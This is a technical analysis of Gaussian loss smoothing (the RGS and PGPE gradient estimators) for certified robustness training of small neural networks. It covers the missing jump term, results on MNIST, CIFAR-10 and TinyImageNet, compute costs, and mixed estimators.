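Balauca and colleagues use a population size of $n=2$ in all their RGS experiments, so an update takes about twice as much computation as in ordinary training. If the loss is linear over the range of the noise, every perturbed copy has the same gradient, so one copy is enough to get it exactly. On the same loss, PGPE with 256 copies of CNN3 gives an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is only about 0.155. If the loss is smooth but curved, with second-derivative matrix $H$, the gradient at perturbation $e_k$ is off by about $He_k$. Averaging $n$ gradients reduces this error in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

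Apart from the noise, training follows the ordinary certified training recipe and uses Adam. The noise scale starts at $10^{-3}$ and drops by a factor of 0.4 each time the learning rate drops by a factor of 0.2. The table shows the schedules, including the one for TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Setting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual increase of the radius | epochs 1–20 | epochs 1–80 |
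| σ = 10⁻³, learning rate 5×10⁻⁵ | epochs 1–50 | epochs 1–120 |
| σ = 4×10⁻⁴, learning rate 10⁻⁵ | epochs 51–60 | epochs 121–140 |
| σ = 1.6×10⁻⁴, learning rate 2×10⁻⁶ | epochs 61–70 | epochs 141–160 |

PGPE adjusts its noise scale during training, but in RGS the noise scale must be tuned by hand. RGS also starts from random weights instead of an adversarially trained network, except in one experiment at large radii that starts from IBP-trained weights.

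### Where the method comes from

Duchi, Bartlett and Wainwright (2012), in *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization*, averaged gradients at perturbed points to minimise convex losses with corners, such as the absolute value. Accelerated gradient methods need a gradient that changes gradually, and smoothing provides one by rounding off the corners. Their algorithm reduces the noise at every step. After $T$ steps with $m$ gradients each, the main part of the error in the loss is proportional to $1/\sqrt{Tm}$, so using more gradients per step reduces it. Earlier analyses of losses with corners had not shown this benefit.

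Their theorems assume that the loss is convex and that smoothing raises it by at most a fixed multiple of the noise scale. A convex function can have corners but no jumps in the interior of its domain, so in this setting the averaged gradient is correct in expectation. Balauca and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that two samples can be enough, but that evidence comes from problems without jumps.

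Balauca and colleagues also credit *Gaussian smoothing gradient descent for minimizing functions (GSmoothGD)* (Starnes, Dereventsov and Webster, 2023), which analyses descent on the smoothed loss without requiring convexity. Its sampling algorithm is closer to PGPE than to RGS because it multiplies each noise vector by the difference between two function values. Its theorems assume that either the function or its gradient is Lipschitz continuous, and both conditions rule out jumps in the function.

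The guarantee for non-convex functions would also be weak for a neural network. With constant noise, it bounds the length of the gradient that the method eventually reaches, but the bound grows with the number of weights to the power 1.5. For CNN3's 5,200 weights and $\sigma=10^{-3}$, it allows a gradient of length about $266\,C$, where $C$ is the most that the gradient can change per unit of distance. The noise moves the weights by only about 0.07.

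One lemma in the paper equates the averaged gradient with the gradient of the smoothed function, assuming only that the function has a finite average under Gaussian noise. As stated, the lemma is false for a function with a jump. The proof divides the difference between the function's values at $\theta+e+h$ and $\theta+e$ by $h$, then moves the limit $h\to0$ inside the average over the noise. For a step of height 1, the share of noisy copies of $\theta$ within $h$ of the step is proportional to $h$, while the slope computed from each of them is $1/h$. Their contribution to the average therefore stays the same size as $h$ shrinks, but taking the limit for each copy separately removes it. The lemma holds for the functions in the paper's theorems.

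A companion paper, *Improved Performance of Stochastic Gradients with Gaussian Smoothing* (Starnes and Webster, 2023), uses the smoothed gradient inside Adam, as RGS does, and again assumes a Lipschitz gradient. It derives formulas for smoothed networks, which avoids sampling. It also gives a theorem that supports reducing the noise gradually. If the loss is convex under strong noise, and the minimum at each noise level lies where descent at the next level will find the next minimum, then some sequence of decreasing noise scales leads to the global minimum from any starting point. Starnes and Webster's example is $\tfrac12(x^4-2x^2)+\sin 8x$, with noise scales of 1, ½, ¼ and 0. The theorem does not give a way to find such a sequence for a new function, and Balauca and colleagues do not show that their schedule meets its conditions.

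Starnes and colleagues warn that shrinking the noise can trap the optimiser in a local minimum. When progress stalls, they suggest checking whether the average loss of the noisy copies is lower than the loss at the unperturbed weights. If it is, at least one copy must be better than the current weights, and one can raise $\sigma$ sharply or restart. RGS already computes the losses of the noisy copies, so the test adds little computation, but two copies give only a rough average, so it would need several batches.

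### The jump term

Suppose first that $\theta$ is a single weight and that the loss is smooth except at points $c_1,c_2,\dots$, where it jumps by $\Delta_j$ (the value just to the right minus the value just to the left). The slope of the smoothed loss is

$$L_\sigma'(\theta)=-\int L(t)\,p_\sigma'(t-\theta)\,dt.$$

Integrating by parts on each smooth piece moves the derivative from the Gaussian density to the loss and leaves a term at each jump:

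$$L_\sigma'(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[L'(\theta+e)\big]+\sum_j\Delta_j\,p_\sigma(c_j-\theta).$$

With many weights, the jumps lie along surfaces. If $S$ is the set of all these surfaces, $\nu(s)$ is the direction perpendicular to the surface at $s$, and $\Delta(s)$ is the change in loss on crossing it in that direction, then

$$\nabla L_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla L(\theta+e)\big]+\int_S\Delta(s)\,\nu(s)\,p_\sigma(s-\theta)\,dS.$$

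The second part is the jump term. RGS estimates only the first part, because a noisy copy has probability zero of landing exactly on a jump. Everywhere else, back-propagation returns the gradient of the surrounding smooth piece. A larger population makes the estimate more precise but does not add the jump term. PGPE includes the jump term because the two copies in a pair can lie on opposite sides of a jump.

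Even small jumps in the loss can matter. At a flat boundary, a jump of size $\Delta$ adds about $0.4\,\Delta/\sigma$ to the slope of the smoothed loss. With $\sigma=10^{-3}$, a jump of 0.001 adds about 0.4.

Averaging over many training images does not solve the problem. The bounds jump at different weights for different images, so the total loss has many small jumps and can look almost continuous. Back-propagation still leaves out every jump, and together the jumps may account for much of the overall slope.

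But jumps in opposite directions can cancel. For $x$ in $[-1,1]$, as $w$ rises past zero, DeepPoly's lower bound for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)+1$ falls by 1, while its lower bound for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w+2)$ rises by 1, from −3 to −2. Balauca and colleagues do not measure the jump term in their networks, so its net size in real training is unknown.

### The one-weight example under RGS

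The first of these two networks is the one-weight example, whose bound is 1 for $w\le0$ and $w$ for $w>0$. Its smoothed gradient is the sum of the average slope, $\Phi(w/\sigma)$, which RGS estimates, and a jump term, $-\phi(w/\sigma)/\sigma$, which RGS misses. The table gives both terms for $\sigma=0.5$, calculated independently of the paper by Balauca and colleagues.

| Weight | Expected RGS gradient | Jump term | Gradient of the smoothed bound |
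|---|---|---|---|
| w = −0.5 | +0.16 | −0.48 | −0.33 |
| w = 0 | +0.50 | −0.80 | −0.30 |
| w = 0.26 | +0.70 | −0.70 | 0.00 |
| w = 0.6 | +0.88 | −0.39 | +0.50 |
| w = 1.5 | +1.00 | −0.01 | +0.99 |

Far from the jump, the two gradients agree. At $w=0$ they have opposite signs, so RGS steps the wrong way. The smoothed bound has its minimum at 0.26, but RGS moves past it. Starting from $w=0.6$ with a step size of 0.25, following the expected gradient moves $w$ to 0.38, 0.18, 0.02 and −0.11 in the first four steps, and to −0.52 after ten. Ordinary gradient descent also crosses the jump but stops at −0.15, where its gradient is zero. RGS keeps moving left because some noisy copies of $w$ still fall to the right of zero, where the slope is 1.

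No choice of $\sigma$ prevents this, since $\Phi(w/\sigma)$ is always positive. Random variation between updates does not prevent it either. With a population of 2, the averaged gradient is always 0, ½ or 1, so $w$ never moves to the right.

### The same bias in control problems

Suh and colleagues proved that zeroth-order estimates stay correct in expectation despite jumps, but their proof for first-order estimates requires stronger conditions, namely locally Lipschitz dynamics and a continuously differentiable cost. In their example of a step from 0 to 1, every sampled gradient is 0, so the average is also 0 even though the smoothed function has a slope. The sample variance, the usual check on an estimate's reliability, is 0 too and so doesn't reveal the error.

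Replacing the jump with a steep ramp makes the first-order estimate correct in expectation, but it is often still wrong in practice. Suppose the ramp has width $r$ and slope $1/r$. At the centre of a ramp much narrower than the noise, about $0.4\,r/\sigma$ of the samples land on the ramp, and the rest have zero gradient. If $r$ is 1% of $\sigma$, about one sample in 250 lands on the ramp, so with a population of 2, over 99% of updates have no sample there. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. Most batches contain estimates that are close to each other but far from the true mean.

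This also limits the benefit of combining RGS with a relaxation such as CROWN-Soft, which gradually changes the slope of a ReLU's lower linear bound. If the change happens over a range much narrower than the noise, few RGS samples will fall within it. Balauca and colleagues also clip large gradients during training, which would reduce the contribution of those samples.

In the control experiments, the bias led the two optimisers to different solutions. With the ball and the pivoting bar, zeroth-order descent found the safe optimum, while first-order descent went past the point where the ball misses and never recovered, much as RGS does in the one-weight example. In a friction task, first-order descent improved faster at first but quickly got worse, because its gradients did not capture the jump where the object slides off a box.

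The bias may matter less in larger problems. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, reproduced it with a steep sigmoid curve but found that it seemed to play a minimal role in standard robotics tasks. In those tasks, controlling the variance of the estimates was enough for strong results, without trying to detect jumps. Their method still combines first-order and zeroth-order estimates, so its success does not show that averaged gradients alone would be enough.

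### The defence of RGS and its limit

Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS does not recover the gradient of the smoothed loss when the original loss jumps. If the loss consists only of flat steps, every gradient is zero and RGS cannot move. They argue that a real loss is better described as

$$h(\theta)=f(\theta)+g(\theta),$$

where $f$ consists of flat steps and $g$ is continuous. The gradients of $h$ and $g$ are equal almost everywhere, so RGS effectively minimises $g$. If the minima of $g$ and $h$ are close enough, RGS can find a good minimum of $h$.

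This condition can fail. In the one-weight example, the original bound is the sum of $g(w)=\max(0,w)$ and a step that equals 1 for $w\le0$ and 0 for $w>0$. The function $g$ is minimized at every $w\le0$, where the original bound is 1, but the original bound is lowest just to the right of zero. Balauca and colleagues do not test how well the minima match in a trained network.

Ordinary training also follows the gradient of $g$, so the argument applies to it too. The argument explains why ignoring the jumps might be harmless, but not why RGS should do better than GRAD. Any advantage over GRAD would have to come from smoothing $g$.

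With more than one weight, the split into $f$ and $g$ may not exist. Balauca and colleagues give the counterexample $h(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\theta_1\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta_2)$. Its jump across the line $\theta_2=0$ is $2\theta_1$, which varies continuously along the line. A function made of flat steps cannot have such a jump. The expected RGS gradient and the gradient of the smoothed loss are

$$\Big(2\Phi\big(\tfrac{\theta_2}{\sigma}\big)-1,\;0\Big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Big(2\Phi\big(\tfrac{\theta_2}{\sigma}\big)-1,\;\tfrac{2\theta_1}{\sigma}\,\phi\big(\tfrac{\theta_2}{\sigma}\big)\Big).$$

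The expected RGS gradient is not the gradient of any function, because the changes in loss it predicts around a closed path need not sum to zero. Consider a rectangular path starting at $(0,\sigma)$. Moving right by 1 raises the predicted loss by 0.68, moving down to $\theta_2=-\sigma$ changes nothing, moving left by 1 adds another 0.68, and moving back up changes nothing. The predicted loss has therefore risen by 1.37 when the weights return to their starting point. Balauca and colleagues conclude that the landscape RGS follows is not well defined, since it depends on the starting point and the path.

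DeepPoly has the same problem with only two weights, for example in the network $y=a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)+1$ with $a>0$ and $x$ in $[-1,1]$. DeepPoly's lower bound on $y$ is 1 for $w\le0$ and $1+a(w-1)$ for $w>0$, so it drops by $a$ at $w=0$. The size of the drop depends on the other weight, $a$, which rules out the split. In a deeper network, the size of a jump will usually depend on many other weights.

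RGS therefore does not strictly implement Gaussian loss smoothing on DeepPoly, CROWN-IBP or HBox, because their bounds are discontinuous. It does on IBP and DeepZ, whose bounds are continuous, so the averaged gradient is correct in expectation.

### Other explanations for the gains

RGS still raises certified accuracy with DeepPoly, perhaps partly because it smooths the loss between its jumps, where DeepPoly's bounds can have many local optima. For example, the rippled bowl $w^2+0.1\,(1-\cos20w)$ has no jumps, so averaging gradients with $\sigma=0.2$ nearly removes its ripples, just as smoothing the loss does. Such smoothing would help with the sensitivity that Jovanović and colleagues describe, but not with the discontinuity.

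RGS also makes the expected gradient change gradually where the ordinary gradient jumps. In the one-weight example, the expected gradient rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as $w$ passes zero. RGS could so reduce the gradient instability that Lee and colleagues measured with tight relaxations. With only two noisy copies, however, random variation between updates offsets some of the benefit.

That variation might itself be useful, because noisy updates can move the weights out of narrow minima that would trap ordinary gradient descent. Where the loss is smooth, averaging over small noise also adds to the loss about $\sigma^2/2$ times the sum of its second derivatives, which favours weights in flat regions. Either effect could improve a network without correcting for any jumps.

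The IBP results are evidence against a general benefit from weight noise. On CNN3 at radius 0.1 on MNIST, RGS lowered certified accuracy from 91.23% to 90.46% with IBP but raised it with CROWN-IBP and DeepPoly. However, IBP already regularises networks strongly, so extra noise might hurt it and still help a tighter relaxation. The comparison also covers only one network and one radius.

Extra computation may also be a factor, since RGS trains for as many epochs as GRAD but computes two gradients per update. The second gradient uses the same batch, so it adds no new images, but a GRAD run twice as long would be a fairer comparison.

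Further experiments could separate these explanations. DeepZ is sensitive but has no jumps, so training it with RGS would test the effect of smoothing between jumps. Increasing the population would reduce the random variation without changing the expected gradient, so if the gains shrank, the variation was probably responsible for some of them. Adding similarly sized random noise to GRAD's gradients, which are computed at the unperturbed weights, would test the variation without smoothing. Balauca and colleagues use a population of 2 throughout and do not train with DeepZ, so their results don't show what causes the gains.

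## Choosing between the two methods

PGPE captures the effect of jumps in the loss, which RGS misses, but PGPE's gradient estimates are much noisier. Balauca and colleagues compared the two methods on three small networks, using DeepPoly for training and MN-BaB for certification. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Network | Weights | Dataset and radius | Natural, PGPE | Natural, RGS | Certified, PGPE | Certified, RGS |
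|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN3-tiny | 1,100 | MNIST, 0.1 | 91.94 | 91.33 | 85.00 | 82.66 |
| CNN3 | 5,200 | MNIST, 0.1 | 97.44 | 97.37 | 91.53 | 91.88 |
| CNN3 | 6,800 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 54.17 | 54.93 | 38.95 | 41.14 |

PGPE's certified accuracy is 2.3 points higher than RGS's on the smallest network, but 2.2 points lower on CIFAR-10. The two methods are almost level on the 5,200-weight network, where RGS certifies 35 more of the 10,000 test images.

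A better verifier would not change the order in any row, because the leading network's certified accuracy is always higher than the other network's adversarial accuracy. But on the 5,200-weight network, that margin is only nine images (91.88% against 91.79%). Balauca and colleagues report no repeated runs for these settings, and a different random seed could easily reverse such a small lead.

### Why the order changes

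Balauca and colleagues suggest that PGPE falls behind because it trains too slowly. Its 128 noise directions per update cover a smaller share of the weight space as the network grows. Ordinary certified training also converges more slowly on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, but PGPE was trained for 150 epochs on both. If this explanation is right, PGPE has the better objective, but that objective helps only if training gets far enough, as it does with 1,100 weights.

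The explanation is plausible, but the number of weights can account for only part of the change. On a linear loss, increasing the number of weights from 5,200 to 6,800 lowers the cosine between PGPE's estimate and the true gradient only from 0.155 to 0.136. PGPE also made more updates on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST (about 58,600 versus 17,600) because the CIFAR-10 batches were smaller. If training was still too short on CIFAR-10, the harder data and noisier batches are more likely reasons than the extra weights.

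Results with other relaxations suggest that the jump term matters too. On the 5,200-weight MNIST network, RGS beats PGPE by 3.4 points with IBP (90.46% against 87.02%), but only by 0.5 points with CROWN-IBP and 0.35 with DeepPoly. IBP's loss has no jumps, so RGS misses nothing there, and the whole gap must come from PGPE's noisier gradients and different training recipe. With the two relaxations that do jump, PGPE makes up most of the gap, as it should if the jump term is useful. (Another possible reason is that PGPE's starting network suits DeepPoly better than IBP.)

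Differences in training also affect the comparison. PGPE starts from an adversarially trained network, while RGS starts from random weights. RGS trains for over twice as many epochs on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST, while PGPE trains for the same number on both, so RGS had relatively more training on CIFAR-10, where it outperformed PGPE. Running RGS from PGPE's starting networks would remove one of these differences. The comparison doesn't include large radii, such as 0.3 on MNIST or 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

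### What each method costs

The two methods differ much more in compute than in accuracy. The table compares them on CNN5 with DeepPoly, both on Nvidia L4 GPUs. Balauca and colleagues estimated PGPE's time from a single epoch, and the totals are the time per epoch multiplied by the number of epochs in the schedule.

| Dataset | Method | GPU-hours per epoch | Epochs | Total GPU-hours | Days on eight GPUs |
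|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGPE | 40 | 150 | 6,000 | 31 |
| MNIST | RGS | 1 | 70 | 70 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGPE | 48 | 150 | 7,200 | 38 |
| CIFAR-10 | RGS | 2.2 | 160 | 352 | 1.8 |

Balauca and colleagues describe RGS as up to 40 times faster, the per-epoch ratio on MNIST. Over a full run, RGS is about 86 times faster on MNIST and 20 times faster on CIFAR-10.

A rough count of operations gives a similar ratio per epoch. For each batch, PGPE computes 256 losses, while RGS computes two losses and their gradients. If a loss with its gradient takes about three times as many operations as a loss alone, PGPE takes $256/6\approx 43$ times as many operations as RGS.

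PGPE takes less compute on smaller networks. A full DeepPoly run on CNN3 takes about 540 GPU-hours for MNIST and 840 for CIFAR-10. CROWN-IBP reduces these to about 42 and 86 GPU-hours but lowers certified accuracy by 1.3 and 1.4 points. HBox is a poor choice for reducing compute because it takes 4.13 GPU-hours per epoch on MNIST, more than DeepPoly's 3.60.

RGS needs less compute than PGPE but far more than MTL-IBP, a leading method that trains on a weighted combination of the adversarial loss and the IBP loss. For CNN5 on CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP takes 3 hours 10 minutes on one L4 GPU, while RGS takes 352 GPU-hours, about 111 times as much. On MNIST, MTL-IBP takes 40 minutes and RGS takes 70 GPU-hours, 105 times as much. These figures are for single runs, and Balauca and colleagues tuned MTL-IBP extensively for each network. However, one could try about a hundred MTL-IBP settings with the compute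 needed for one RGS run.

RGS is slow mainly because of DeepPoly; smoothing only doubles the time of ordinary DeepPoly training. Without smoothing, the CIFAR-10 run would still take about 176 GPU-hours, or 56 times as long as MTL-IBP. A faster relaxation would therefore save more time than faster smoothing. CROWN-IBP is the obvious candidate, since its runtime grows more slowly with depth. When RGS is used to train CNN3 on MNIST, certified accuracy is 90.71% with CROWN-IBP and 91.88% with DeepPoly.

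The computation DeepPoly requires also limits the size of the network. On CNN5-L, RGS takes about 330 GPU-hours for MNIST and 700 for CIFAR-10, on the more powerful A100. Balauca and colleagues consider DeepPoly too computationally demanding for CNN7, the network of 13 to 17 million weights that leading methods use.

### A procedure for choosing

The comparison is too small to show exactly where one method overtakes the other, but together with the costs it supports four checks.

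1. Check whether the bounds have a usable gradient. If they come from branch and bound, or from a verifier that only returns "certified" or "not certified", use PGPE. Bounds from alpha-CROWN do have a usable gradient if one holds the optimised slopes fixed.
2. Count the weights. With about 1,000, PGPE is worth trying. With 5,000 or more, start with RGS. Between these sizes there are no results to go by.
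3. Measure how strongly jumps affect the slope of the loss. If they hardly matter, RGS gives nearly the same gradient as smoothing the loss, at a much lower cost.
4. Compare the cost of several runs with the budget, since the noise scale or learning rate may need tuning.

For the third check, counting jumps is not enough, because jumps in opposite directions can cancel. A better test compares two estimates of the same slope. Average the gradients at many noisy copies of the weights, and let $u$ be the direction of the average, scaled to length 1. Then draw $N$ new noise vectors $e_k$ and use pairs of losses to estimate the slope of the smoothed loss along $u$:

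$$\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{(u\cdot e_k)\,(L_k^+-L_k^-)}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Compare this with the average of $u\cdot\nabla L$ at the same copies. Apart from sampling error, the difference is the jump term along $u$.

The test works in large networks because it estimates only one slope. On a linear loss, 1,000 pairs give the slope along the gradient with a standard error of about 4.5%, regardless of the number of weights. In the one-weight example at $w=0$ with $\sigma=0.5$, the slope is 0.50 from the gradients but about −0.30 from the pairs, so RGS would move the wrong way. A close match is less conclusive than a mismatch, because jumps could still push the weights perpendicular to $u$.

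PGPE is a realistic option for a small controller that reads four sensors and chooses one of three actions. With two hidden layers of 24 neurons, such a network has only 795 parameters. Balauca and colleagues see networks of this kind as PGPE's natural use, and give aircraft control and embedded medical devices as examples.

With 10,000 training examples, PGPE would compute 384 million bounds over 150 epochs. At the speed measured on CNN3-tiny, this would take about 43 GPU-hours, while RGS would take less than one. It makes sense to run both and keep the network with the higher certified accuracy on validation data. Training with PGPE directly on a complete verifier would take over 1,000 hours of computation even at a hundredth of a second per verification, so one might use the verifier only in the last few epochs.

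For an image classifier such as CNN5 on CIFAR-10, with 281,000 weights, RGS is the better choice because DeepPoly has gradients and PGPE would take 7,200 GPU-hours instead of 352. If the slope test shows a large jump term, PGPE still needs more compute than most projects have, and a relaxation with fewer or smaller jumps is more practical. An IBP-based method without smoothing is the better choice when only a few GPU-hours are available or the network is as large as CNN7.

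### Mixing the two estimators

It is also possible to combine both kinds of estimate in each update. Suh and colleagues propose an alpha-order estimator (unrelated to alpha-CROWN) for control problems:

$$\hat g_\alpha=\alpha\,\hat g_1+(1-\alpha)\,\hat g_0,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

Here $\hat g_1$ is the average of sampled gradients, as in RGS, and $\hat g_0$ is an estimate from sampled function values, as in PGPE. The two use independent samples. If their sample variances are $v_1$ and $v_0$, the variance of the mixture is smallest at

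$$\alpha^*=\frac{v_0}{v_0+v_1}.$$

This rule, called inverse-variance weighting, gives more weight to the less noisy estimate. It is unreliable near jumps, because averaged gradients can have little variance and still be wrong. Suh and colleagues therefore add an accuracy constraint. Let $B=\|\hat g_1-\hat g_0\|$, and let $\epsilon_0$ be a confidence bound on the error of $\hat g_0$. The constraint is

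$$\epsilon_0+\alpha B\le\gamma,$$

where the user chooses the tolerance $\gamma$. The mixture lies at a distance $\alpha B$ from $\hat g_0$, which itself lies within $\epsilon_0$ of the true gradient, so by the triangle inequality the total error is at most $\gamma$ whenever the confidence bound holds. The best weight is the smaller of $\alpha^*$ and $(\gamma-\epsilon_0)/B$. If $\epsilon_0>\gamma$, there are too few samples for any guarantee, and the method sets $\alpha=0$ and uses only $\hat g_0$.

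The one-weight example shows why the constraint is necessary. At $w=0$ with $\sigma=0.5$, the true slope is −0.30 and the average gradient is +0.50. The variance of a single sample is 0.25 for the first-order method and 0.22 for the zeroth-order method with the loss at the unperturbed weight subtracted. Inverse-variance weighting gives $\alpha^*=0.47$ and a mixed slope of about +0.08, which has the wrong sign. If $\gamma-\epsilon_0=0.1$, the constraint lowers $\alpha$ to 0.125, and the mixed slope becomes −0.20.

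In the experiments of Suh and colleagues, the mixture relied mainly on function values near jumps and more on gradients elsewhere. On a simulated tennis task with 21 parameters, the mixture and the purely zeroth-order method both learned to return the ball, and the mixture was slightly faster. The purely first-order method still missed many balls.

Onoda and colleagues repeated these experiments in 2026 and found the tolerance $\gamma$ hard to set, because suitable values ranged from 0.005 to 100 million across tasks. With only 10 samples on the task of throwing a ball past a wall, the method set $\alpha$ to zero and ignored the gradients. Yet first-order estimates usually help most when samples are few, because they have lower variance.

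Their alternative decides whether to trust the gradients by comparing how much the gradients and the function values vary. For a quadratic function under Gaussian noise,

$$\mathrm{Var}[\nabla f]=\frac{2\,\mathrm{Var}[f]}{\sigma^2}-2\,\|\mathbb{E}[\nabla f]\|^2.$$

A jump makes the function values vary without a matching variation in the gradients, so the left side becomes too small. Onoda and colleagues multiply the first term on the right by $1-c$ to allow for functions that are not quadratic, and add a margin for sampling error on the left. If the left side is still smaller, they use only $\hat g_0$. Otherwise they use inverse-variance weighting. In the repeated experiments, $c=0.3$ worked on every task, and any value from 0.1 to 0.9 gave similar results.

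The test can miss a jump when the noise is large. In the one-weight example at $w=0$ with $\sigma=0.5$ and $c=0.3$, the two sides of the test are 0.25 and 0.26 before adding the margin. With almost any margin, the test would accept the gradients, and the mixed slope would have the wrong sign. With $\sigma=0.1$, the right side is about 29, and the test detects the jump easily.

Onoda and colleagues tested the alpha-order estimator, which guards against jumps, on two simulated walking robots with very stiff ground contact. It did no better than plain inverse-variance weighting, even after tuning. They got the best results by computing a separate inverse-variance weight for each time step and each component of the action. Certified training has no time steps, but one could similarly use a separate weight for each layer.

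None of these papers reports a mixed estimator in certified training. Suh et al. and Onoda et al. work on control problems, and Balauca et al. use PGPE and RGS only separately.

The number of network weights would be a serious obstacle. On a linear loss with a gradient of length 1, the estimate from one PGPE pair has a variance of about 5,200 for CNN3 on MNIST. If a single RGS gradient has a variance of 1, inverse-variance weighting with equal numbers of samples gives RGS a weight of 0.9998, and the jump term almost disappears. The accuracy constraint would instead leave only PGPE, because PGPE's typical error with 128 pairs is 6.4 times the gradient's length and any useful tolerance would set $\alpha$ to zero. Reducing the error to the gradient's length would take about 5,200 pairs per update.

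A simpler combination is to train with RGS first and then continue with PGPE. RGS would do most of the training with less compute, and PGPE could then correct for the jumps that RGS missed. Twenty epochs of PGPE on CNN3 for MNIST would take about 72 GPU-hours. If they raised certified accuracy clearly more than twenty more epochs of RGS did, that would suggest that those jumps had been limiting RGS's accuracy.

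## Certified accuracy compared with training without smoothing

Balauca and colleagues compared smoothed training with ordinary certified training (GRAD) at radii of 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 1/255 on TinyImageNet. They certified every network with MN-BaB. Each dataset has 10,000 evaluation images, so one percentage point is 100 images.

The choice of verifier can reverse the ranking of two training methods, because some methods depend on it far more than others. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, retrained the leading methods with shared code and certified them with several verifiers. For a large CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP at 2/255, IBP bounds certified 54.22% of the images and MN-BaB certified 55.99%. For the same architecture trained with MTL-IBP, IBP bounds certified only 0.62%, while MN-BaB certified 64.41%.

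### PGPE on CNN3

The table gives natural and certified accuracy in percent for the small network CNN3.

| Dataset and radius | Relaxation | Natural, GRAD | Natural, PGPE | Certified, GRAD | Certified, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 96.02 | 94.52 | 91.23 | 87.02 |
| | HBox | 94.79 | 96.12 | 88.18 | 90.57 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 94.33 | 96.69 | 88.76 | 90.23 |
| | DeepPoly | 95.95 | 97.44 | 90.04 | 91.53 |
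| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 91.02 | 89.16 | 77.23 | 74.00 |
| | HBox | 83.75 | 86.58 | 57.86 | 70.52 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 86.97 | 90.57 | 70.55 | 71.95 |
| | DeepPoly | 85.70 | 91.05 | 66.69 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 48.05 | 44.55 | 37.69 | 34.09 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 44.49 | 51.19 | 35.75 | 37.51 |
| | DeepPoly | 47.70 | 54.17 | 36.72 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 34.63 | 30.48 | 25.72 | 21.75 |
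| | CROWN-IBP | 31.60 | 32.36 | 22.66 | 21.40 |
| | DeepPoly | 33.06 | 31.37 | 22.97 | 22.19 |

With GRAD, IBP has the highest natural and certified accuracy in all four settings, so the paradox of certified training still holds on this network when a complete verifier is used. With PGPE, DeepPoly has the highest certified accuracy in all four settings, but it leads IBP by less than half a percentage point at the two large radii.

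The best method with smoothing, DeepPoly with PGPE, has higher certified accuracy than the best without it, IBP with GRAD, only at the small radii (91.53% against 91.23% on MNIST and 38.95% against 37.69% on CIFAR-10). At the large radii its certified accuracy is lower, at 74.28% against 77.23% on MNIST and 22.19% against 25.72% on CIFAR-10. A better verifier would not change which method is ahead in any of the four settings, because the lower-scoring method's adversarial accuracy is always below the other's certified accuracy. At the small radii, the gain in natural accuracy is larger than the gain in certified accuracy, at 6.1 points on CIFAR-10.

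PGPE lowered IBP's certified accuracy by 3.2 to 4.2 points in every setting. IBP's loss has no jumps for smoothing to remove, so this drop roughly measures how much PGPE's noisy gradients and different training recipe reduced accuracy. Despite the same disadvantages, DeepPoly's certified accuracy rose in three of the four settings and fell by 0.8 points in the fourth. Its change in accuracy was 3.2 to 10.8 points better than IBP's.

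However, PGPE may disadvantage IBP more than DeepPoly, because it starts from an adversarially trained network. IBP bounds on such a network are usually very loose, so IBP training has to shrink the intervals in every layer before its loss becomes informative. DeepPoly's bounds are tighter from the start, so training needs to tighten them less.

Some of DeepPoly's gains over GRAD may also come from starting with an adversarially trained network, since GRAD starts from random weights. Balauca and colleagues do not report a run of GRAD with DeepPoly from the same adversarially trained weights, which would be needed to isolate the effect of smoothing.

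### RGS with and without smoothing

RGS gives a cleaner comparison, because it differs from GRAD only in the weight noise and the second gradient per update.

For CNN3 on MNIST at radius 0.1, adding weight noise with RGS raised certified accuracy by almost two percentage points with the CROWN-IBP and DeepPoly relaxations. With IBP, it lowered certified accuracy from 91.23% to 90.46%.

Balauca and colleagues trained DeepPoly with and without RGS in five settings. The table splits the lead of DeepPoly with RGS over IBP into the change from replacing IBP with DeepPoly and the change from adding RGS. Certified accuracies are in percent, and differences are in percentage points.

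| Network, dataset and radius | IBP | DeepPoly | DeepPoly with RGS | Change from relaxation | Change from RGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN3-tiny, MNIST, 0.1 | 82.46 | 68.47 | 82.66 | −13.99 | +14.19 |
| CNN3, MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 90.04 | 91.88 | −1.19 | +1.84 |
| CNN5, MNIST, 0.1 | 95.82 | 95.95 | 97.15 | +0.13 | +1.20 |
| CNN3, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 36.72 | 41.14 | −0.97 | +4.42 |
| CNN5, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.36 | 53.16 | 54.91 | +7.80 | +1.75 |

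RGS raised DeepPoly's certified accuracy in every comparison. On CNN5 it also raised natural accuracy, from 98.50% to 98.97% on MNIST and from 65.43% to 67.88% on CIFAR-10. The 14-point gain on CNN3-tiny is probably not typical, because the unsmoothed DeepPoly run there was exceptionally poor and might have done much better with a different random seed.

On CNN5, DeepPoly beats IBP even without smoothing, so the paradox disappears in these two settings. On CIFAR-10, smoothing contributes only 1.75 points of DeepPoly's 9.55-point lead. Balauca and colleagues write that the advantages of Gaussian loss smoothing grow with network depth. The lead over IBP does grow from CNN3 to CNN5, but mostly because IBP falls behind. IBP's errors can grow exponentially with depth, which makes a tighter relaxation more valuable.

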